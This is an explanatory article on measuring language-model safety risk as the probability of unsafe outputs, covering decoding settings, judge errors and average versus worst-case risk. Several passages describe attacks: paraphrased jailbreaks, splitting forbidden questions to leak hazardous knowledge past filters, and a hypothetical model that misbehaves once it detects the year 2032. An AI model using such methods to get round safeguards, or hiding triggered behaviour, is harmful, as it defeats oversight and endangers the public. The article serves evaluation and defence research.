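# AI safety risk defined as the probability of unsafe outputs, and its limits under adversarial inputs

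## Risk as the probability of an unsafe output

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. AI safety researchers therefore define a model's risk on a given input as the probability that its answer will be unsafe, for instance because it contains working instructions for a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such material. This makes unsafe answers rare but seldom impossible, so it is natural to use a probability to measure how rare they are.

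Even rare failures matter when a model is heavily used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in public use process billions a day. A failure too infrequent to appear in testing can still appear in use. The measure is also limited because every such probability refers to a particular input or mixture of inputs, and an attacker can search for an input that the mixture hardly contains. A model may be very safe on average and still fail almost every time on a prompt the attacker has chosen.

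### How a model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, units of text such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each new token is chosen. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Separate software called the decoder then picks one token, usually by drawing at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the decoder draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

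At no point does the model choose among whole answers. The token probabilities nevertheless settle the probability of every whole answer, through the chain rule of probability. If x is the input and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L, then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. The product shrinks fast as answers get longer. If every token in a hundred-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the answer as a whole would have a probability of about 0.00003. Even a perfectly ordinary answer is improbable taken alone, so a useful measure of risk has to add up a great many answers.

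### The definition

Let x be the input, or prompt: the whole text that the model receives before it answers, including the developer's hidden instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation. Let U be the unsafe set, the collection of all answers that count as violations. In practice a judge, which may be a person or another model, decides what belongs in U, and judges make mistakes. The per-input risk is

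R(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every y in U

In words: take each unsafe answer, find the probability that the model gives it in reply to x, and add these probabilities together.

Jones and colleagues call this quantity the elicitation probability of a query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it the "query-risk" in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) call it a harmfulness probability in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. It can also be written as an expected value. If we label each answer 1 when it lies in U and 0 when it does not, R(x) is the average label over an endless series of draws. A single test answer carries little information about the risk because it gives only a 0 or a 1, while the risk can take any value in between. A prompt with a risk of one in ten and a prompt with a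 risk of one in ten million will both most likely return something harmless on the first try.

The definition also applies to a partly written answer. *ProbGuard* (2026), a method for stopping unsafe answers early, estimates the probability that continuing from the current point will end in an unsafe response. The risk before a token is the average of the risks after each possible token, weighted by that token's probability. R(x) can therefore be low even if the risk after an unlikely token is close to 1. Nazeri and colleagues found such a case in one experiment, where a low-probability token kept appearing among the ten most likely choices and harmful answers followed once the decoder picked it.

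The possible answers to an input form a tree. The input is the root, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a complete answer. Computing R(x) exactly would require having the judge label every leaf, then adding up the probabilities of the unsafe ones. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of length L, there are about V to the power L leaves. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 and answers of 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, give about 9.5 × 10⁹³ leaves. At 128 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments of Nazeri and colleagues, the number of leaves for the same vocabulary has about 600 digits. Any published figure for R(x) is therefore an estimate or a bound, except in artificially small cases.

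### A worked example, and the effect of sampling settings

As a simplified example, suppose a model can give only four answers to a harmful request, each one token long: a refusal, a piece of harmless advice and two unsafe answers. The risk is the sum of the probabilities of the two unsafe answers. At the model's own probabilities, shown in the temperature 1 column below, this is 0.00007 + 0.00003 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

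| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.97 | 0.99905 | 0.841 | 1 |
| Harmless advice | 0.0299 | 0.00095 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Unsafe answer A | 0.00007 | 0.0000000052 | 0.0071 | 0 |
| Unsafe answer B | 0.00003 | 0.00000000096 | 0.0047 | 0 |
| **R(x)** | **0.0001** | **0.0000000062** | **0.012** | **0** |

Temperature is a setting of the decoder. The decoder raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1 (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*). At τ = 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities. The four squares sum to about 0.9418 and the two unsafe ones to 0.0000000058, so the risk is about 6 in a billion. The risk has fallen by a factor of 16,000 without any change to the model. At τ = 2 the decoder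 takes square roots instead, and the risk rises to more than 1 in 100. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy decoding, in which the decoder always takes the most likely token. Here that token is the refusal, so the risk is zero.

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely output even more likely, so it raises the risk when that output is unsafe. If the unsafe answer had a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.4 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the risk to 0.69, and greedy decoding would raise it to 1.

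Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens. A top-k setting keeps only the k most likely tokens, and a top-p setting keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, only the refusal would remain in the example.

Nazeri and colleagues found a similar effect of temperature in a real system. For a weapons-related request to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the lower bound they could prove on the risk rose from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.8. These bounds come from a search with a limited budget, and the true risks may be far higher, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

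Temperature acts on each token separately, and for answers longer than the one-token example, this differs from applying it to the answer as a whole. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) shows the difference with two-token answers in which each token is a or b. Answers that begin with b have a total probability of 0.4 at temperature 1. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling would cut that total to 0.213, but a temperature of 0.5 cuts it only to 0.308, because the decoder samples the first token without accounting for what can follow. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures differ in general. Evaluators therefore can't convert a risk figure measured at one temperature into a figure for another, and have to measure the risk again at the new temperature.

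Greedy decoding needs particular caution because it reduces R(x) to 0 or 1. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For most of the requests, the measured risk was therefore zero under greedy decoding but small and real at temperature 1.0. The 74.0% figure also depends on the sampling settings. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) list a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 as the model's defaults in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, and the share would probably be smaller under those settings.

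Prompts that a model refuses seem to be the most sensitive to sampling temperature. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), sampling at temperature 2 weakens the internal features that accompany refusals, while prompts that a model answers harmlessly under greedy decoding carry little risk even at that temperature.

Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable either. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can affect the last digits of a sum. A busy server handles requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied for first place, the rounding can change which one is chosen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs varied with the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch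 size. Such variation can also affect safety. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) cites a survey in which switching the software that runs the model changed the success rate of jailbreaks (inputs built to defeat safety training) by 8.9 percentage points on identical weights. R(x) therefore describes a model together with its decoder settings and, to a lesser degree, the hardware and software that run it.

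### Chance in the output, chance in the input, and choice

R(x) is defined for a fixed input, so its only randomness comes from sampling tokens. In use, the input also varies, in two different ways.

An evaluator can treat ordinary users' prompts as random draws from some distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolate this source of randomness by running small models at temperature 0, so that each input has exactly one output. They ask how often a randomly drawn input leads to a particular token. Their probabilities, between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand, reflect only the random choice of input. Nazeri and colleagues object that this work, and that of Jones and colleagues, neglects the randomness of the model itself. The objection is fair to Wu and Hilton's setup but not to that of Jones and colleagues, who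 define a probability over sampled answers for each query and then treat the queries as random draws.

An attacker chooses prompts rather than drawing them at random, and can keep looking until one works. Wording alone can make a large difference. Angell and colleagues had a separate language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. If users hit on that paraphrase only occasionally, it adds little to the average risk over inputs, but an attacker who knows about it can send it every time, so the maximum risk matters more than the average in his case. Sampling outputs for the original wording, however many times, would not have revealed the difference.

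### When the output is a course of action

So far, y has been text for someone to read, but some models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Angell and colleagues count both the reasoning and the answer as the output, even when the judge evaluates only the answer. R(x) then includes every chain of reasoning that ends in an unsafe answer.

For an agent, a system in which a language model plans and uses tools such as e-mail or a database, the output is the whole sequence of actions it takes. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one sampled token can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result and changes every later step. The chain rule still applies. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) obtain the probability of a whole run by multiplying together the probabilities of each action and of the result that follows it. Lin and colleagues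 simplify this by treating the tools' responses as fixed once the agent has made its call, so the only randomness comes from the model's own tokens. This assumption is reasonable in a test environment but less so on the live internet, where a web page may change between two runs.

The unsafe set must also consist of whole sequences, because actions that are harmless separately can be unsafe together. *SafetyDrift* (2026) points out that an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an e-mail may have leaked them. A judge that checks each action by itself would pass both.

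## What counts as an unsafe output, and who decides

R(x) depends on the unsafe set U as much as on the model. An evaluator who adds a class of answers to U raises the measured risk even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers define U in several ways, and the judges that decide whether an output belongs to it make errors. When the risk is small, their error rate can be much larger than the risk itself.

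### Three ways to define the unsafe set

The simplest definition of U is a fixed set of strings that doesn't depend on the input. With a blacklist, for example, any answer that contains a forbidden word belongs to U. Nazeri and colleagues allow this kind of judge in their work on proven bounds. Two evaluators with the same list will always agree, but the list flags refusals that contain a forbidden word and misses harmful instructions that avoid it.

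Nazeri and colleagues also require U to be closed under continuation, which means that if an answer is in U, so is every longer answer that begins with it. The idea comes from formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware, software and control systems. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle has violated its safety requirement whatever it does next. The condition saves a great deal of work because once the judge labels a partial answer unsafe, every leaf beyond that point in the tree is unsafe too. The evaluator can then count the probability of reaching that point without exploring the tree beyond it.

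Closure gives an odd result when an answer states a falsehood and then corrects it. Suppose a user asks for the maximum dose of a medicine, and the model gives a dangerous figure, says it made a mistake and gives the right one. Closure puts the whole answer in U because the text up to and including the wrong figure is unsafe, but a judge who reads the finished answer would probably pass it. If the model gives the wrong figure in 20% of its answers and corrects itself in three quarters of those, the risk is 0.20 under closure and 0.05 if the judge passes every corrected answer.

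Which figure is appropriate depends on the use. Closure suits cases where later text cannot undo the harm, such as when a reader may act on the text as it appears, an agent has already sent an e-mail, or the output contains weapon instructions followed by a disclaimer. A blacklist satisfies closure automatically because a forbidden word stays in the text. A human or neural network that judges whole answers may not satisfy it, in which case the shortcut fails because it would give 0.20 as a "lower bound" on a risk of 0.05.

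A third definition makes the label depend on the input as well as the output. For example, "yes" is a harmless answer to whether Paris is in France, but a dangerous answer to whether two medicines that interact badly are safe together. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that assigns each input x its own set of forbidden answers, U(x). Angell and colleagues also use a judge that takes both the request and the answer into account. The formula for R(x) stays the same because each x has a fixed set, but the set's dependence on the input matters when an evaluator compares or averages risks over many inputs. Each U(x) can still be closed under continuation.

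Whether an output is unsafe may depend on facts about the user that the prompt doesn't include. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm to a particular user from 1 to 7, and its examples of a 7 include advising someone with no income to take on major debt. The same advice would presumably score lower for a wealthy user. If neither user mentions money in the prompt, a label based only on the prompt and the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

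### Scores, severity and likelihood

An evaluator can also give each answer a behaviour score instead of sorting answers into two groups. Some theoretical work uses scores from −1 to +1, including a theorem on whether prompts can bring out rare behaviour. If every safe answer scores +1 and every unsafe answer −1, the score carries the same information as the risk:

expected score = (1 − R(x)) × 1 + R(x) × (−1) = 1 − 2R(x)

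A risk of 0.0001 corresponds to an expected score of 0.9998. This conversion does not work when intermediate scores are possible, because an expected score of 0 could then come from a model that always gives borderline answers or from one that gives excellent and terrible answers equally often.

Many yes/no labels start out as graded scores. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the judge scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. An answer scored 0.5 therefore adds nothing to the risk, and an answer scored 1 adds the same amount as one scored 0.75.

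R(x) mainly loses information about severity, because it gives a crude insult the same weight as working instructions for a weapon. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, uses a scale from 0 to 10 instead. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic consequences. The scale rates the intent behind the request, so vague and detailed answers to the same request get the same score. Averaging the scores also loses information, since an average of 0.01 could mean one answer in a hundred at level 1 or one in a thousand at level 10. Evaluators would do better to report a separate risk for each level.

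Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, multiply severity by the probability that someone carries out the threat, given the model's response. Applied to every possible answer to an input, their measure would be

H(x) = Σ P(y | x) × severity(y) × Pr(execution | y), summed over every y

R(x) is the special case in which the last two factors multiply to 1 for every unsafe answer and 0 for every safe one. Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of execution falls as the cost of acting rises, but they do not measure that probability. Cost includes expertise, equipment, time and legality. A language model rates cost and severity, and people check a sample of the cost ratings.

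In one study, models refused most reliably when the threat had the highest cost, meaning it was hardest to carry out. One of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models complied with 34.4% of requests at severity 3 and the lowest cost level, but with none at the same severity and the highest cost level. Harmful prompts from two collections of real conversations had low costs, while those in four standard benchmarks had costs 1.47 times as high on average. A low risk on a benchmark may therefore partly reflect requests that few users make.

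This pattern is better supported than the product of the likelihood and severity ratings. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, a nuclear weapon can count for at most five times as much as the mildest harm, so petty offences would outweigh catastrophes if they were assumed to be even modestly more likely. The ratings are useful for sorting requests into groups, but I would not read their product as an amount of harm.

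### People disagree about the label

Human judgement is the usual standard for testing an automated judge, but people also disagree about what is harmful. *PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) found that annotators' traits, such as their education and their experience of toxicity, help explain systematic disagreement. Recruiting more annotators of the same kind would therefore settle the label on that group's average without removing the disagreement.

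In a pilot for *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, specialists often disagreed when they gave each response a single harm score. *SciHazard* attributes this to specialists weighting two questions differently: whether a reader could carry out the instructions, and how much new risk the response creates. One expert might give the same score to a detailed but low-risk procedure and a theory of an extreme weapon without working parameters, while another might give them opposite scores. The benchmark therefore scores the two questions separately.

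Evaluators also have to decide whether an answer must be correct to count as harmful. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, rated willingness to comply, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. Chen and colleagues used a separate measure that took usefulness into account. When they sent Llama 3.2 3B harmful requests with no attack added, 28% counted as successes under the usual test on one benchmark, but the usefulness score was only 0.05. Yan, Sun and colleagues worry in *Confusion is the Final Barrier* that a model may invent criminal-sounding content and the judge may accept it as real. Labeling compliance is a reasonable way to test whether refusal training works, but it overstates the danger to the public.

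### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a model's true risk is 0.0001, and the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers (its sensitivity) and 1% of safe answers (its false positive rate). Among a million answers, 100 are unsafe and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe answers. The observed rate is 10,089 in a million, or about 1.01%. This is about a hundred times the true risk, and over 99% of the flags are false alarms.

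A correction exists, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which statisticians also use for medical screening tests:

corrected risk = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0001, the true value. But the calculation requires knowing the false positive rate almost perfectly. If the evaluator believes the rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected risk is 0.0012, twelve times too high, and if they believe it is 1.1%, the result is about −0.001, which is impossible for a probability.

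*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the variance of the corrected figure. Applied to unsafe answers, the formula multiplies the uncertainty about the false positive rate by (1 − R)², which is almost 1 here, and the uncertainty about sensitivity by R², which is one in a hundred million, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly affects the variance.

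If an evaluator estimated the false positive rate from 1,000 safe answers labelled by people, the corrected risk would have a standard error of about 0.0035, 35 times the risk. Reducing the error to the size of the risk would take about 1.25 million labelled safe answers. Labelling that many randomly drawn answers would reveal about 125 unsafe ones, so the evaluator would no longer need the judge. Having people check only the flagged answers takes far less labelling. In the example, they would review 10,089 answers, find the 90 real cases and divide by the sensitivity to get the total of 100 unsafe answers.

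The correction is also unreliable with weak judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge's sensitivity is higher than its false positive rate, meaning the judge does better than guessing. As the two rates approach each other, the correction's denominator shrinks. The result then becomes unstable and its uncertainty range can widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

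Judges can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of agents that handle customer transactions and estimated that it caught about 20% of failure patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that this zero rate could not bound the true rate without independent human data. A zero count in a large sample would give an upper bound if the evaluator knew how often the judge catches a failure in a single turn. That sensitivity was unknown here because the 20% referred to patterns of failure, not single turns.

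### How accurate judges are in practice

*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers the most direct test of judges under attack. Its researchers collected answers from four open models under several attacks, kept those that one automated judge had flagged, and had people label 6,642 of them. People found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

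The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% that guessing would achieve. Accuracy also varied with the model under test. When harmful requests were undisguised, one judge was right about 45% of the time on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on answers from a larger Gemma model. This variation undermines the correction, which assumes that error rates measured on one set of answers apply to the next.

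The test was harder than ordinary use because it included only answers that one judge had already misjudged or flagged as unsafe. It left out the plain refusals that make up most output, so the results do not give a false positive rate for all answers. Judges do better on clear cases. On 253 answers that three annotators had labeled unanimously, the best small judge tested by Chen and colleagues reached an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 86.5%.

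False alarms distort results most when an evaluator samples many answers and counts the attack as a success if any one of them is flagged as unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack that makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

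The same caution applies to Angell and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests when each was sampled 10,000 times. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. False alarms were probably rarer than that, because the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B. But this evidence is indirect, and the judge may err more often on one model's style than on another's.

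### Harm that no single answer contains

A perfect judge would still miss some harm, because a person can combine harmless answers into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to learn forbidden information, and can do so by asking innocent-looking questions and piecing the answers together. Each answer may lie outside U, so R(x) can be zero for every question even though the attacker learns the forbidden information.

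They measure the attacker's gain by how far his belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question moves. If he gives that answer a probability p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Multiplying by p₁ keeps small beliefs from counting too much. With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives only about 0.02.

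In the experiment, a small language model attacked a larger model behind a safety filter, seeking answers to forbidden multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting up the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a conventional jailbreak method. It triggered the filter 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15. On chemistry, the difference in leakage for that attacker was not statistically significant. Choosing the right answer on a test also takes far less ability than making a weapon, so the experiment is better evidence that information leaks than that the leaks are dangerous.

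Evaluators would catch some of these cases if they treated a whole conversation as one output, as they do for agents. They would still miss questions spread over several accounts or several companies' models, and the attacker draws the final inference without using any of those models.

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the expected leakage instead. Their example mechanism returns an empty answer at random, often enough to keep the worst-case leakage per question within a limit ε. If an answer could leak 2 units and the limit were 0.1, even honest users would receive the real answer only 5% of the time, and the total leakage could still grow with the number of questions. The mechanism also requires the developer to know what attackers already believe, so it serves better as a proof of the trade-off between safety and usefulness than as a practical defence.

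### Public information and dual-use requests

Leakage gives a sensible result for public information because it is zero when the model tells an attacker a fact they already know. A yes/no set of unsafe outputs does not account for what the user already knows, so a chemistry textbook's contents would count as unsafe even if the user had the book. The "net-new risk" score in *SciHazard* addresses the same problem.

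Public information can still be harmful, since a model can save a novice weeks of searching. The rubric in *CourtGuard* (2026), a system for applying written safety policies, gives its lowest threat score to general principles widely available in legitimate teaching materials. Material from educational sources that someone has concentrated or optimised for misuse gets a medium score, as do partial methods that cut the required effort by 30 to 60%. These thresholds are policy choices that two companies could reasonably make differently.

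Dual-use requests are even harder to label. A security engineer and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock and receive the same answer, so a judge that sees only the text has to give both answers the same label. If the label is "unsafe", R(x) counts help to the engineer as a failure, and if it is "safe", R(x) leaves out the help to the burglar. An evaluator could weight the answer by the share of askers who mean harm, but usually doesn't know that share, and an attacker can pose as the engineer.

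### Can anyone define the goal precisely?

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made security goals harder to define. Earlier research concentrated on adversarial examples, such as photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. The permitted attack and its success were both exactly defined. An attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255, and succeeded if the classifier labeled a cat as guacamole. With a language model, almost any text is a permitted attack, and success means "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. Even a request to repeat a harmful passage would count as a successful attack, although it reveals no new weakness.

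Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks is conceptually simpler than making an image classifier robust. The classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives in any context. They answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and cite work by Glukhov and colleagues on splitting up questions. I find this convincing for knowledge, but less so for acts such as deleting a database without permission, where an evaluator can check the result directly.

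Another reply is that the old problems were precise because researchers had simplified them, and the field is now tackling real security. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating attacks can be valuable when the harm is clear, even if the problem is loosely defined. For scientific progress, they recommend narrower, formally defined problems. R(x) with a fixed judge is such a problem, because the judge determines every answer's label. But a developer could install the same judge as a filter and block everything it flags. The measured risk would fall to zero, while every harmful answer the judge misses would still reach the user.

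## Average risk and worst-case risk

Once an evaluator has chosen an unsafe set and a judge, each input x has a single risk R(x). But a deployed model receives millions of different inputs, so a single figure for the whole model has to combine their risks. There are several ways to do this, and two models can score the same on one measure but differ by a factor of a million on another.

### Five measures over many inputs

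Let D be the input distribution, which gives each input x a weight D(x), the probability that a randomly chosen query is x. An evaluator might take D from the logs of real conversations or from the questions in a benchmark. The simplest measure is the mean of the risks under these weights:

average risk = Σ D(x) × R(x), summed over every input x

This is the probability that one random query from D gets an unsafe answer. It doesn't distinguish a slight risk on every prompt from a severe risk on a few, so evaluators also measure the share of inputs whose risk exceeds a threshold t:

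F(t) = Pr(R(x) > t), for a random x from D

Jones and colleagues call this share the behavior frequency. With t at 0.5, it counts only prompts that fail more often than not.

Suppose n queries, x₁ to xₙ, are drawn independently from D. Angell and colleagues give the probability that the largest risk among them, max R(xᵢ), exceeds t as 1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ. If one input in 10,000 has a risk above 0.5, a batch of 30,000 queries has a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

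The aggregate risk of a batch is the probability of at least one unsafe output when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − R(x₁)) × (1 − R(x₂)) × … × (1 − R(xₙ))

Each bracket is the probability that one answer is safe, so the product of the brackets is the probability that every answer is safe. Over enough queries, the aggregate risk can be high even if the largest risk from any single query is tiny.

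Worst-case risk is the largest R(x) over a stated set S of allowed inputs, such as every prompt up to a certain length. It does not use D. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines robustness as one minus the largest risk from any attack in a stated set.

Jones and colleagues call the largest risk among n random queries the "worst-query risk", which is easy to confuse with worst-case risk. A billion random queries will almost certainly miss an input with a weight of 10⁻³⁰, but if that input is in S, it counts towards the worst case as much as any other.

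### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A has a risk of one in a million on every input. Model B always fails on one prompt, which makes up one in a million ordinary queries, and never fails on any other. The table compares them over a million ordinary queries, with S containing every input.

| Measure | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | How likely is one ordinary query to get an unsafe answer? | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
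| Share of inputs with risk above 0.5 | How common are prompts that usually fail? | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Largest risk among the million inputs | How risky is the worst prompt that ordinary users happen to send? | 0.000001 | 1 with probability 63%, otherwise 0 |
| Aggregate risk | How likely is at least one unsafe answer in all this use? | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-case risk | How likely is failure on the most dangerous prompt there is? | 0.000001 | 1 |

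The 63% comes from 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 1 − 1/e. For model B, this is the probability before anyone knows which queries will arrive. Once they have arrived, the aggregate risk is 1 if they include the bad prompt and 0 if they don't. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but approximate the result as 1, which is the expected number of unsafe outputs. The expected number is close to the probability of at least one unsafe output only when it is much smaller than 1.

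The two models have the same aggregate risk because, for batches of n independent queries, its average over all possible batches is 1 − (1 − average risk)ⁿ, however the risk is spread over inputs. The number of failures also follows the same distribution for both models, so an evaluator who only counts failures in ordinary traffic can't tell A from B. Resending the failed prompts would reveal the difference, since model A would almost certainly answer safely the second time and model B would fail again.

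An attacker who knows B's bad prompt succeeds on the first attempt. Against model A, no prompt works better than any other, and a thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who sends random queries from D would need a million attempts on average against either model. B is therefore more dangerous only if people can find bad prompts faster than by random search, or share those they find.

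Sharing a bad prompt also changes the average risk. If someone posts B's bad prompt online and one query in a thousand copies it, B's average risk rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand without any change to the model, while A's stays the same.

The shift can also happen without an attacker. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Clues to that date would be extremely rare in prompts from 2025 but could be very common in 2032.

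### Why a low average allows near-certain failure

Expected-case security means that the average risk over a stated D lies below a chosen threshold. Both models have it for any threshold above one in a million, yet model B fails with certainty on its bad prompt. The general argument has three premises:

1. An average weights each input by how often it occurs. Input x adds D(x) × R(x) to the average, which is never more than D(x), however risky x is.
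2. An attacker does not draw inputs from D but picks them for their high risk.
3. The set of allowed inputs contains prompts to which D gives almost no weight.

A small average risk puts almost no limit on the worst-case risk. If an input x makes up a fraction D(x) of queries, its risk R(x) is at most the average risk divided by D(x). With an average risk of one in a million, a prompt that makes up one query in a thousand can have a risk of at most one in a thousand, but a prompt that makes up one query in a million or fewer can have a risk of 1.

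The first premise is arithmetic, and the third is hard to dispute for a system that accepts any text. The argument shows that inputs causing near-certain failure could exist, but evidence that a trained model has them must come from attacks. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, points to AlphaZero-style game-playing systems, which play better than any human but are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. It raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average performance as systems improve.

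The second premise is open to objection because some attackers' inputs do resemble random draws. Many people copy prompts from a forum and never adapt them, and Jones and colleagues assume attackers of this kind in their tests of misuse. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea to a red team, a group that a developer asks to attack its own model. We can treat the team's work as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities, rather than as a search for particular inputs, and ask how likely that process is to produce an input that causes an unsafe output.

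The attacker's chance of success is also an average, but over the attacker's own distribution of inputs instead of that of ordinary users. That distribution changes whenever attackers learn something new. The Alignment Research Center also warns that users may search for bad inputs with more resources than the developer used. Even the average rate of unsafe outputs on the red team's inputs would then be too low an estimate.

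### What an average does bound

A low average still limits how common dangerous prompts can be. If a share s of inputs have a risk of at least t, they alone add at least s × t to the average, so s can't exceed the average divided by t. This is Markov's inequality:

Pr(R(x) ≥ t) ≤ average risk / t

If the average risk is one in a million, at most two inputs in a million can have a risk of 0.5 or more, and at most one in 10,000 can have a risk of 0.01 or more. Model B reaches the bound at t = 1, since exactly one in a million of its inputs has a risk of 1.

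The bound is useful for a small release. In a trial with 1,000 queries, the chance that any of them has a risk of 0.5 or more is at most 1,000 × 0.000002, or 0.2%. At a billion queries a day, the same bound allows 2,000 such queries. Both calculations assume that the queries come from D, so the bound does not apply to someone who is deliberately looking for high-risk queries.

To cover attackers, we need to compare their inputs with ordinary ones. Let Q be the distribution of an attacker's inputs, and let M be the largest value of Q(x)/D(x), the factor by which the attacker favors a prompt compared with ordinary users. Then

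average risk under Q = Σ Q(x) × R(x) = Σ D(x) × [Q(x)/D(x)] × R(x) ≤ M × average risk under D

The middle step multiplies and divides by D(x), so D must assign nonzero probability to every input the attacker might send. The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one. Wu and Hilton use the same reweighting to estimate the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution in which that event is common.

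Suppose ordinary users' prompts follow a distribution D, attackers' prompts follow a distribution Q, and attackers use no prompt more than M times as often as ordinary users do. If M is 1,000 and the average risk under D is one in a million, the average risk under Q is at most one in a thousand. This bound weakens as M grows, and at M = 1,000,000 it reaches 1, which is true of any probability.

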